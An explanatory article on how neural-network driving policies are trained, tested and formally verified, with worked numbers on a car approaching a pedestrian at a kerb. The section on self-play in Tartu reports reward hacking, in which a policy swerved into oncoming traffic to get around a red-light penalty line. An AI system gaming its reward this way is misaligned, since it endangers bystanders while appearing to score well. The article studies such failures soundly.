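# Learned driving policies among human drivers and pedestrians: verification, interaction and the risk to bystanders

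## Learned driving policies and the people around them

An automated car is a car whose software does some or all of the driving. The core of that software is the policy, a function that takes in what the car perceives and outputs what the car does next, such as hold speed, brake or move left. For decades, engineers wrote policies by hand, as rules. Now the policy is increasingly a neural network, and nobody specifies what it should do at a given junction. It learns its behaviour in training, either from recordings of human drivers (imitation learning) or through trial and error, mostly in simulation, with a numerical score for each moment of driving (reinforcement learning).

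Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest American operator of driverless cars. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counts 15 US cities, and Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Among Chinese companies, Baidu (2026) reported about 34 million autonomous kilometres for its Apollo Go service in the third quarter of the year, and Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis according to its stock exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Tesla, a later entrant, claimed 10 million autonomous miles in December, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether the total includes miles with a human supervisor.

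All these cars share streets with people who have nothing to do with the companies. A car's safety depends on what those people do, which depends partly on the car. Nobody has a model of drivers and pedestrians that can be trusted in the rare moments that end in a collision. So even if a company tests a policy over millions of miles or proves theorems about it, its argument that the policy is safe can still depend on a guess about people. The problem arises even in an ordinary scene where a car approaches a crossing with no traffic light and an adult is standing at the kerb.

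### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually split the driving task into four jobs, which they collectively call the driving stack. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the scene, such as an adult standing still at the kerb, facing the road. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes cars that use three kinds of sensor for this. Lidar times reflected laser pulses to measure three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain and fog. A detailed stored map gives the software advance information about the road, such as a crossing ahead.

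Prediction then estimates where everybody will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed for the car. Control turns that plan into brake pressure and steering angle.

The software predicts what the adult will do before it plans what the car will do, which assumes that the adult's behaviour doesn't depend on the car's. This assumption works for a falling branch, but less well for somebody who is watching the car and will step out if it slows.

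Learning has replaced rules most fully in perception, but it changes the safety question most in planning. A hand-written planner might contain a rule like "if a person stands within one metre of the kerb and faces the road, slow to 5 m/s". Anyone can read that rule, argue about it and test it. But the person may be waiting for a bus, reading a phone, waving the car through, or holding back a child who wants to run. Each case needs its own rule, and eventually the rules conflict.

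Waymo gives a similar account of the software as a whole. It says the industry began with many specialised modules (one to detect pedestrians, one to track cars, one to notice a green light), which became unmaintainable as they multiplied. The company has since moved to fewer, larger networks that learn from data which features of a scene matter. The trend extends beyond Waymo. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes imitation and reinforcement learning as common in simulation and increasingly common in cars on the road. Pony AI tells its investors that it uses reinforcement learning to get beyond the limits of human driving data.

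The most fully learned design is the end-to-end network, which turns raw camera pixels into steering commands with no separate stages for an engineer to inspect. Waymo rejects the pure form because it is hard to trace how such a network arrives at a decision. Its own cars have a runtime safety layer, a separate component that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. Waymo is defending its own design against rivals that have chosen differently, and the safety layer is itself partly AI. But the worry about tracing decisions is fair, and it applies in some measure to every learned planner, including Waymo's. An engineer can point to the line of code when a rule makes the car yield, but when a network does, the cause is spread over millions of numerical weights, and reading them does not show what the car will do for the next pedestrian at a kerb.

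### Assistance and driverless operation

Whether a mistake by the policy becomes a crash depends on who else is there to catch it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (a person does everything) to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed, but a person must watch the road and take over at any moment. Level 4 removes that person: the system performs the whole driving task and never needs to hand it back, as long as it stays inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers intend it for. Level 5 is the same without the limits. (Level 3 is an in-between arrangement, where the car drives itself for a while but may call the person back.)

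At Level 2, a collision at the crossing usually takes two failures, one by the software and one by the supervisor. A good record at Level 2 reflects the performance of both, so it is hard to tell from it how the policy would do alone. Waymo goes further and calls the gradual improvement of a driver-assistance system into a driverless one a false summit, since human supervisors handle situations that the software would otherwise have to face. Again, the company has an interest in saying so. Tesla's approach is much closer to the gradual one. According to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Tesla started its service in Austin in June 2025 with safety operators in the cars, removed them the following January, and has since opened limited services elsewhere in Texas and in Florida. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where it lacks the permits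 for driverless passenger service, people still drive its ride-hailing cars.

Companies change the operational design domain when something goes wrong. UA.News reports that Waymo stopped its service in San Antonio for five months after cars got stuck on flooded roads. Waymo also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

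Driverless cars still sometimes get help from humans. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff assisted its Californian cars 161,824 times, which Hubbard calculates from the state regulator's data as about four times per hundred rides. This help is useful when a car has stopped and cannot find a way to continue, but not when it has a second or two to respond to somebody stepping off a kerb.

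### Where people enter the mathematics

Researchers usually model driving as a Markov decision process, a model of decisions taken one step at a time. The *state* $s$ is everything relevant at one moment, such as the position and speed of the car and of the adult. The *action* $a$ is what the car does next, either a braking and steering command or a short planned path. The *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *transition function* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, given the current state and action. The *reward* $r(s, a)$ is a number that scores the action in that state, perhaps slightly positive for progress and very negative for a collision.

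Other people enter through the transition function. To see how, divide the state into the car's part $c$ and the people's part $h$, and take time steps so short that nobody can react within one. Then

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = P_{\text{car}}(c' \mid c, a)\; P_{\text{people}}(h' \mid h, c)$$

The first factor is mechanics. Tyres, brakes and mass determine it, and engineers can measure it on a test track. The second factor describes how people move, given where they are, what they have in mind and what the car is doing. Nobody has an equation for this factor, which also contains $c$. The car's action at this step changes its speed, which affects what the adult does at the next step.

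Part of $h$ is also hidden from the car. Rahmani and colleagues point out that an automated car has no access to other people's intentions, goals or planned manoeuvres. The software must infer them from movement, context and traffic rules, so in practice the policy works from incomplete observations of the state. Many training methods treat everyone else as part of the environment, with behaviour that is fixed, scripted or supplied by a separate model. The survey gives good reasons for this approach, which takes little computation and matches what a real car can know. But the approach assumes that $P_{\text{people}}$ stays the same while the policy changes.

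### The crossing in numbers

Now give the scene some figures. The car is travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) and is 40 m from the crossing. Suppose that 0.5 s passes between the decision to brake and the moment the brakes bite, and that the car then slows at a steady 6 m/s², which is hard braking. With $v$ for speed, $t$ for the delay and $b$ for the deceleration, the stopping distance is

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 13.4 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.4^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 6.7 + 15.0 = 21.7 \text{ m}$$

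That leaves 18.3 m to spare, so the car can continue at full speed for about 1.4 s and still stop short of the crossing. If it continues for longer and the adult steps out, it cannot stop in time. If it responds half a second too late, it reaches the crossing at about 9 m/s, or 20 mph.

The margin depends heavily on the assumptions. On a slippery road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 36.6 m and the margin shrinks from 1.4 s to a quarter of a second. All of this belongs to the first factor, though, and engineers know how to handle it.

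During the 1.4 s, the car could either slow down or hold its speed and watch. If it starts slowing at once, a much gentler deceleration of 2.7 m/s² is enough to stop. That is plainly right if the adult wants to cross. But if the adult is waiting for a bus, the car has stopped unnecessarily, and the driver behind may not have expected it. A car that did this at every occupied kerb would hardly get through a city centre. Holding speed beyond the 1.4 s, however, relies on the adult staying where they are for the 1.6 s until the car reaches the crossing.

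How well that assumption holds depends on the people near the road. Suppose a policy holds speed unless the adult moves. In one town, one adult in 100,000 steps out during those 1.6 s, while in another, where people are used to cars giving way, one in 1,000 does. (Both numbers are invented.) The same network would face a hundred times as many emergencies in the second town. Safety is therefore a property of the policy and the people together, and a claim that a policy is safe is incomplete without a description of who is on the pavement.

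A driving policy can also change how the people around it behave. If automated cars reliably stop, people may come to count on it and step out sooner. This makes recorded traffic a poor test of a driving policy. An image classifier can be tested on a fixed set of photographs because its answers don't change the photographs. Waymo compares a test on replayed traffic to stepping into a video, where the other cars move but don't react to the automated car.

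The usual remedy is a closed-loop test, but the term has a weaker and a stronger sense. Rahmani and colleagues use the weaker one, in which a policy runs in closed loop if it receives fresh observations at every step instead of following a path fixed at the start. A test can meet that definition even if the adult at the kerb is a recording that will stand there or step out regardless of what the car does. Testing the crossing requires the stronger sense, in which the car's actions also change what the people do.

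### Bystanders

The adult at the kerb is a bystander, meaning a person outside the automated car who is exposed to its risk without having chosen to ride in it. Cyclists and the drivers and passengers of other cars are also bystanders.

Waymo's rules for teenage riders, as reported by Infobae, show how a passenger's position differs from a bystander's. Someone aged 13 to 17 may ride alone only with the authorisation of a parent or guardian, and must wear a seat belt. The parent gets a text message with a link to follow the trip live. If something goes wrong, support staff contact the teenager and can add the parent to the call. Children under 13 may not ride without an adult.

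None of this applies to a 12-year-old on the pavement as the same car goes by. Nobody asked for the consent of the child or the child's parents. The child has no belt or airbag. People in other cars do, but they had no more say in the matter. The child also has very little information, with no driver's face to read and no way of telling whether the software has registered a person at the kerb or how it will respond. Pedestrians still have to cross the road even if they distrust the company, while a distrustful passenger can take a bus.

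Waymo's cars often drive empty, and bystanders are then the only people at risk. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and Hubbard calculates that 47.9% of those miles, about 16 million, had no rider aboard.

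## How driving policies are trained, and what the reward leaves out

A driving policy begins as a neural network with random weights, which cannot drive a car safely. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network drives well, so engineers need a way to measure good driving. In imitation learning they compare the network's driving with that of human drivers, and in reinforcement learning they write a reward that scores it.

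### Copying human drivers

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. Engineers cut recordings of human driving into pairs, each made up of an observation $o_t$ (what the car could perceive at time $t$) and the action $a_t$ that the driver took. Training then looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

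The loss is small when the network assigns a high probability to what the human driver did. Suppose a recorded driver braked gently on seeing an adult at the kerb. A network that gives gentle braking a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one that gives it 0.01 adds 4.6.

Errors can compound when the cloned policy drives, because its own actions affect what input it gets next. If it brakes slightly later than the human did, the car is 20 m from the crossing at a speed that careful drivers rarely have at that point, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do. The policy's next action is therefore less reliable, and a mistake puts the car in a situation even less like the recorded ones.

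Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second for a minute, 600 in all, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each. If it recovers at once from every mistake, the expected number of bad decisions is 0.06. In the worst case, a single mistake permanently puts the car in situations unlike those in its training data, and every later decision is bad too. The expected number is then about $0.0001 \times 600^2 / 2 = 18$, or 300 times as many. Real policies fall somewhere in between, so a network can predict recorded actions very accurately and still drive badly.

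More recordings alone don't solve the problem, as Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. As a remedy, they use DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), in which the student policy drives in simulation and an expert labels each state the student reaches with the action the expert would have taken. This gives the student examples of how to recover from its own errors. The method requires an expert, which Rowe and colleagues train by reinforcement learning.

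Each recording also shows only one outcome. If the driver slowed and the adult crossed, the recording doesn't show what the adult would have done had the driver kept going.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

$r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the expectation is an average over all the drives the policy might produce. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and five decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one.

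Most of the systems below use a policy-gradient method, which improves the policy in small updates. For each update, the policy drives through thousands of simulated scenes, choosing its actions with some randomness. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward usually follows from each state. The training software subtracts this estimate from the reward that actually followed to get the *advantage* of the action. If holding speed near the crossing brought more reward than the critic estimated, the software changes the policy's weights to make holding speed slightly more probable there, and if it brought less, the software makes it less probable. The policy then drives again with the new weights. The most common version, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far one update can move the probabilities.

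Training in simulation doesn't require anyone to know the right action in advance, and it gives the policy plenty of practice at recovering from its own mistakes. But the policy learns about a danger only if that danger occurs in the simulation. If a simulated adult steps out once in 1,000 approaches, training on the other 999 favors holding speed.

Through imitation, a policy can learn the unwritten manners of ordinary driving, but it gets no experience of consequences. Reinforcement learning provides that experience, but only the reward determines which consequences matter. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced BC-SAC, a method that added reinforcement learning to imitation on recorded traffic to make policies more robust in safety-critical scenes.

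### Training at Waymo and Xiaomi

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes how the company trains its driving policy, which it calls the Driver. The Simulator generates traffic for the Driver, and the Critic evaluates the driving and flags what went wrong. Waymo adapts all three from one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model, then trains smaller versions because the large ones are too big to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles.

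Waymo trains the Driver by reinforcement learning in the Simulator, with the Critic's help. A second, slower training loop uses logs from driverless cars. The Critic searches the logs for poor driving, and Waymo generates a better alternative for each case and adds it to the training data. Waymo then tests the retrained Driver in simulation and releases it once it passes the company's safety process. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but it now has far more driverless mileage, so the Driver increasingly learns from corrected versions of its own past driving.

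This is the company's own account, and it gives neither the terms of the reward nor their weights. In August 2026, Waymo added that without a discerning Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But the Driver, Simulator and Critic share a foundation model, which brings back some of that risk. If the model wrongly predicts that adults at kerbs will stay put, the Simulator may generate adults who do, and the Critic may not flag a Driver that relies on that prediction. Road data can expose such an error, and the runtime safety layer may catch some of its effects, but an error that matters only once in a very large number of encounters could take a long time to show up.

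*DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, trained a policy by reinforcement learning from random weights, without copying any human action. Recordings supplied only the 922,703 starting scenes and the destinations. Training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. Xiaomi has since put a policy of this kind, trained on the company's own logs, into a small fleet. The published evidence from the road is a video demonstration in dense city traffic, with no collision rate.

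Unlike Waymo, Xiaomi has published its reward. The policy loses 1 point for a collision and at least 2 for leaving the road, depending on speed. It gains 0.5 for reaching the destination and up to 1 more over a full run for driving quality, which is the product of six scores, including comfort and time to collision. Because the scores are multiplied, smooth braking cannot make up for driving dangerously close to somebody. *DriveZero* lists only one collision penalty, which is no larger for hitting a person. Whether losing 1 point is enough to deter the policy from risking a collision depends on how much reward it gains by taking the risk.

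### A reward for the crossing

Take the car from the earlier example, travelling at 13.4 m/s and 40 m from an adult at the kerb, and score its next ten seconds with a simple made-up reward:

- **Progress:** +0.01 for each metre.
- **Comfort:** −0.01 for each second of braking harder than 2 m/s².
- **Collision:** −$C$, and the run ends.

If the car holds its speed and nothing happens, it covers 134 m and scores 1.34. If it gives way, it brakes for 5 s at 2.7 m/s², stops after 40 m and waits, for a score of 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, which is 0.99 lower than in the first case.

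Now let $p$ be the probability that the adult steps out when the car can no longer stop, and assume that this always ends in a collision at the crossing. Ignoring the discount, the expected score for pressing on is

$$(1-p) \times 1.34 + p\,(0.40 - C)$$

which is higher than 0.35 whenever

$$p < \frac{0.99}{0.94 + C}$$

| Collision penalty $C$ | Pressing on scores better if the adult steps out less often than |
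|---|---|
| 1 | 51 times in 100 |
| 10 | 9 times in 100 |
| 1,000 | about 1 time in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 time in 100,000 |

With a penalty of 1, the best-scoring policy drives on even if it hits the adult half the time. This mistake is easy to miss in a list of reward terms, particularly when the progress reward is 0.01. A penalty of 1,000 is just enough to make the car give way in the town where one adult in 1,000 steps out, but far too low where one in 100,000 does.

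If engineers make the collision penalty very large, the policy may never pass anyone standing near a road, and a single simulated collision can outweigh thousands of ordinary drives in a training update. A real policy has intermediate options that reduce the conflict between delay and risk, such as slowing to a speed from which it can still stop later. But somebody still has to decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk to the adult.

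If the simulated adult always yields, the mistake is in the human model, and changing the reward cannot correct it. Then $p = 0$ throughout training, and pressing on scores 1.34 against 0.35 however large the penalty $C$ is. If one in 1,000 real adults steps out, the policy will hit one in every 1,000 that it passes this way.

Recorded pedestrians produce a different error. In the training setup that *DriveZero* describes, pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. An adult who crossed because the original driver slowed will still walk out when the car in training hasn't slowed. A policy can learn from this that people ignore traffic, which is wrong but makes it drive more cautiously.

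The made-up reward also leaves out nearly everything the adult cares about except being hit. Cars lose no points for passing close enough to frighten somebody, or for streaming past so steadily that the adult can never cross.

Flawed rewards are common in published research too. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) developed eight simple sanity checks for reward functions, applied them to work from leading venues and found "near-universal flaws". Their survey predates the systems described here, but some old problems persist. In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) note that simulated drivers rewarded only on arrival learn to accelerate unnaturally to get there sooner.

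### Learning from copies of itself

A driving policy trained by reinforcement learning needs other road users to practise with. In self-play, these are copies of the policy. This removes the need for a separate model of human behaviour, and the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, where the only aim is to beat the opponent, but a driving policy has to coordinate with people who did not learn to drive through self-play.

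The largest published experiment is Apple's *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). It trained one network in a simulator called Gigaflow, where the network controlled every moving car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world. The network drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and its training used no human driving data. The reward covered reaching goals, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying signals and driving smoothly.

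To stop all the copies from behaving alike, the researchers gave each one its own random weights for these terms. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. Each copy was given its own weights but not the others', so it had to handle cars whose driving styles it had not been told.

In simulated traffic made up of its own copies, the resulting policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. It also did well on outside benchmarks with other kinds of simulated traffic. In 44,097 scenes based on Waymo recordings, it had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged that it had caused, and could have avoided, five of them.

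Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give mostly sound reasons for excusing the rest. Many of the 187 scenes began with the car already touching something. Their treatment of another benchmark is harder to accept. A fifth of the policy's infractions there involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road without reacting to anything, and they attribute these to the benchmark's limitations. But a child chasing a ball may not react either, and whether the car can stop depends partly on the speed the policy chose beforehand.

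Scale alone doesn't prepare a policy for unfamiliar traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports a self-play policy that almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of itself but did worse among rule-based cars, and longer training did not close the gap. According to the paper, Gigaflow's random reward weights largely solve this problem but require a great deal of simulation.

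### What self-play missed in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed much of Gigaflow's training method but used smaller networks and a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the policy. They then studied the policy's behavior closely.

One driving simulator represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars for crossing it. In about 16% of 110 inspected red-light violations, the driving policy steered into the oncoming lane and went around the end of the line. This is reward hacking, where a policy collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. Most of the other violations were harmless by comparison, since the car had already crossed the line when the light changed.

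The researchers deliberately included nothing in the reward for stopping at stop signs, because their map did not distinguish these from the far more common give-way signs. Of 117 stop-sign violations they watched, 62% happened when there was nobody to give way to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

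The most revealing test used 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed. The same policy controlled both cars. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, even though it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene. The two copies of the policy had learned to avoid each other without using the priority rules. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and might not brake. Sisask and colleagues therefore list too much reliance on other vehicles' cooperation among the policy's failures.

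The researchers also tested a case very close to the crossing example. When a pedestrian stood waiting at a marked crossing, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian walked across on a fixed path, the policy stopped in 14%, drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15%, and passed behind in 71%. The researchers count passing behind as yielding, but it is safe only if the pedestrian doesn't hesitate or turn back. The pedestrians in training also followed fixed paths and never did either.

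The reward weights partly explain this. With the settings used for testing, a collision with another vehicle at 13.4 m/s subtracts 2.34 points and reaching a waypoint adds 0.25, so the policy loses more in one such collision than it could gain from all eight waypoints on a route. It gets no points for stopping to let a waiting pedestrian cross.

These failures don't show that self-play must go wrong in this way. The Tartu policies scored far below Gigaflow on the same benchmarks, and Gigaflow ran very few red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe its reward for traffic lights was much the same. They don't know why it avoided the loophole, so an engineer who copied the Gigaflow reward could not count on the same behaviour.

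### Adding half an hour of human driving

One response is to write more reward terms. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried the opposite. Their reward was +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. To make the policy drive like a person, they first trained a small network $\tau$ by behaviour cloning on 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then froze it and used it as an anchor during self-play, with the loss

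$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss. The second measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ from the anchor's in the situations the policy gets into, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on that difference. The policy can depart from human habits, but only where the gain in reward outweighs the penalty.

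They tested the policies in 10,000 recorded scenes that the policies had not trained on, with everyone else replaying their recorded movements:

| Training method | Human demonstrations | Collisions the policy caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Imitation, then fine-tuning in simulation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

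The anchor cut collisions by two-thirds, though the car left the road more often. It also lengthened the average run from 3.8 to 6.4 seconds. Runs were shorter without it because discounting rewards early arrival. The collisions were also milder with an anchor. With self-play alone, 23.3% involved a change in speed of more than 15 mph, compared with 2.0% for an anchored policy.

The method relies on more recorded data than the half hour suggests, since the maps, starting positions and destinations also came from Waymo's data. The replayed people in the test could not react to the car, and Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still an open question how well the results carry over to real roads. On the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases.

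The demonstrations also came only from the recording car, so they contain no examples of a pedestrian deciding whether to cross. They can teach a policy to approach a kerb where someone is standing at about the speed a human driver would. But if one adult in 1,000 steps out at the last moment, 30 minutes of driving will almost certainly not include an example, and the policy has to learn that case from simulated pedestrians controlled by copies of itself.

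## What can be proved about a neural-network driving policy

A mathematical proof can cover every situation in a stated range, including those that never came up in training. That makes proof attractive for rare events, such as an adult stepping out at the last moment. Researchers call the search for such proofs formal verification, and they often succeed for small networks. The search gets much harder as the network grows and as the drive gets longer. Someone also has to specify what the people near the car might do.

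### Checking a single decision

The simplest proofs concern one decision. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, set up the problem with a network $f$, a set $\mathcal{X}$ of inputs and a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of unsafe outputs. The policy violates the property if at least one input leads to an unsafe output:

$$\exists\, x \in \mathcal{X} : f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

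Suppose the adult at the crossing has just stepped into the road. Let $\mathcal{X}$ contain every state in which the car is 22 to 24 m away and travelling at 13.0 to 13.4 m/s, and let $\mathcal{Y}$ contain every braking command weaker than 6 m/s². Braking at 6 m/s² stops the car in time from every state in $\mathcal{X}$, since the longest stopping distance is 21.7 m. But $\mathcal{X}$ contains infinitely many states, so testing them one at a time cannot cover them all.

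Some solvers translate the network and the unsafe condition into a system of constraints and search for an input that satisfies all of them. If a solver finds one, engineers get a counterexample, such as a car at 23.1 m and 13.2 m/s that brakes too gently. If the solver shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

Other solvers compute a set $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{X})$ that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from $\mathcal{X}$. This is usually an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every possible outcome and some impossible ones as well. The conclusion depends on how it lies relative to the unsafe set:

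- If $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{X}) \cap \mathcal{Y} = \emptyset$, the policy is proved safe for this property.
- If $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{X})$ lies entirely inside $\mathcal{Y}$, every input in $\mathcal{X}$ produces an unsafe output.
- If the two sets partly overlap, nothing follows, because the overlap may consist entirely of outputs the network never produces.

This condition is easy to get wrong. Marzari and colleagues write that a policy violates the property if and only if $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{X})$ is contained in $\mathcal{Y}$. Read literally, a policy that brakes too gently in only half of the states would count as safe. Their worked example also has a mistake. A robot facing an obstacle must not choose "forward", but the set they give as unsafe is the one where "left" or "right" scores higher than "forward", which is what the robot should do. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement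 Learning Verification*, instead use $\mathcal{Y}$ for the outputs the network is required to produce, so in their notation a proof needs $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{X})$ to lie inside $\mathcal{Y}$.

### Loose bounds and how to tighten them

The simplest way to compute $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{X})$ is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the network with a range. If an input lies between 2 and 8, adding 2 gives a range of 4 to 10. To multiply a range by a weight, the solver multiplies both ends and swaps them if the weight is negative. To add two ranges, it adds their lower ends and their upper ends. Many networks then apply ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The solver applies ReLU to each end of the range. Repeating these steps for each layer gives a range for the output.

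The method is fast, but the range can be far too wide. Take a tiny network that feeds one input into two identical neurons and subtracts one result from the other:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$$

Both ReLU neurons receive the same $x$, so subtracting one output from the other always gives 0. For $x$ in $[0,1]$, however, each neuron's output has the range $[0,1]$, and subtracting one range from the other gives $[-1,1]$. This calculation does not account for the shared input, so it allows one neuron to be 1 while the other is 0.

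Suppose any output above 0.3 is unsafe. The range $[-1,1]$ overlaps the unsafe set, so the solver cannot prove the property from this bound. It can instead split the input range and bound the output on each part separately. Two halves give a bound of ±0.5 each, which is still too wide, but four quarters give ±0.25, which proves the property. In general, $n$ equal parts give a bound of $\pm 1/n$. Splitting wherever the bound is too loose to settle the question is called branch and bound.

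Splitting takes little computation with one input, but with 40 inputs, halving each range once gives $2^{40}$ cases, or about $10^{12}$. A computer that checks a million cases a second would need 13 days to check them all. If each range were cut into quarters, as the tiny network required, it would need 38 billion years.

Good solvers therefore split selectively and keep more than a pair of numbers for each neuron. In linear relaxation, the solver bounds each neuron between two straight-line functions of the input. For $x$ in $[0,1]$, ReLU$(x)$ equals $x$, so both lines are $x$ and the difference between two copies of ReLU$(x)$ is exactly 0. If $x$ ranges from −1 to 1, ReLU bends at 0 and no single line matches it, but it stays between $x/2$ and $(x+1)/2$. These lines bound the difference by ±0.5, compared with ±1 from intervals.

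Even with clever bounds, no known algorithm for exactly verifying a ReLU network avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs 0, so a network with $k$ of them can have up to $2^k$ combinations to check. Both surveys cite 2017 work by Katz and colleagues for the result that exact verification of these networks is NP-hard, and most computer scientists doubt that any algorithm can avoid exponential growth on such problems. The result doesn't show that a particular driving policy is impossible to verify. A large network whose output changes smoothly can be easier to verify than a small, erratic one.

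### What solvers can do now

Developers of these tools compare them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools on up to 25 sets of problems, with at most six hours of computing for each set. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer, which discouraged guessing. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It accepts many kinds of network, including transformers, the type behind large language models. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural-network verification as an open problem.

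Marzari and colleagues compared verification tools on small policy networks that steer aircraft away from each other, balance a pole or land a simulated spacecraft. Many tools performed similarly on a standard aircraft problem. On the other tasks, tools based on bounds like those above scaled better than exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

Some tools map the whole region of inputs where a policy fails, instead of only reporting whether it can fail. On one aircraft network, the exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method called RF-ProVe covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. The approximate map might be more useful to an engineer, although it is not a proof. At the crossing, it would show the speeds and distances at which the policy brakes too gently, and the engineer could use these to retrain the policy.

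All of this assumes that somebody can define the input set. That was easy at the crossing because the inputs were a distance and a speed. An end-to-end network receives camera pixels, and nobody knows how to define "an adult stepping into the road" as a set of pixel values. Researchers can instead take one image and check every version in which each pixel changes by at most a small amount. Such a proof covers slight sensor noise, but not the same adult in a different coat. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) make the same complaint about proofs for physical systems in general, which typically assume that the software already knows where the obstacles are, to within some error.

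### Following the car through time

The property at the crossing also starts too late. It covers only cars that are at least 22 m away when the adult steps out. If the policy keeps the car at the same speed until it is 15 m away and the adult then steps out, the proof doesn't apply, and even a perfect response will not prevent the collision.

Closed-loop verification covers the whole approach. The solver begins with a set $R_0$ of starting states and bounds the actions the policy could take in them. It then uses a model of the car and its surroundings to compute a set that contains every state the car could be in a fraction of a second later, and repeats the calculation from there:

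$$R_{k+1} \supseteq \{\, F(s, \pi(s), w) : s \in R_k,\; w \in W \,\}$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the action the policy takes in state $s$, $F$ is the model that gives the next state, and $w$ is whatever happens that the car doesn't control, including other people's movements. $W$ is the set of all values of $w$ that the proof allows for. The car is proved safe over the period if none of the sets $R_0, R_1, R_2, \dots$ contains a collision. (Solvers for continuous time also have to cover the moments between steps.)

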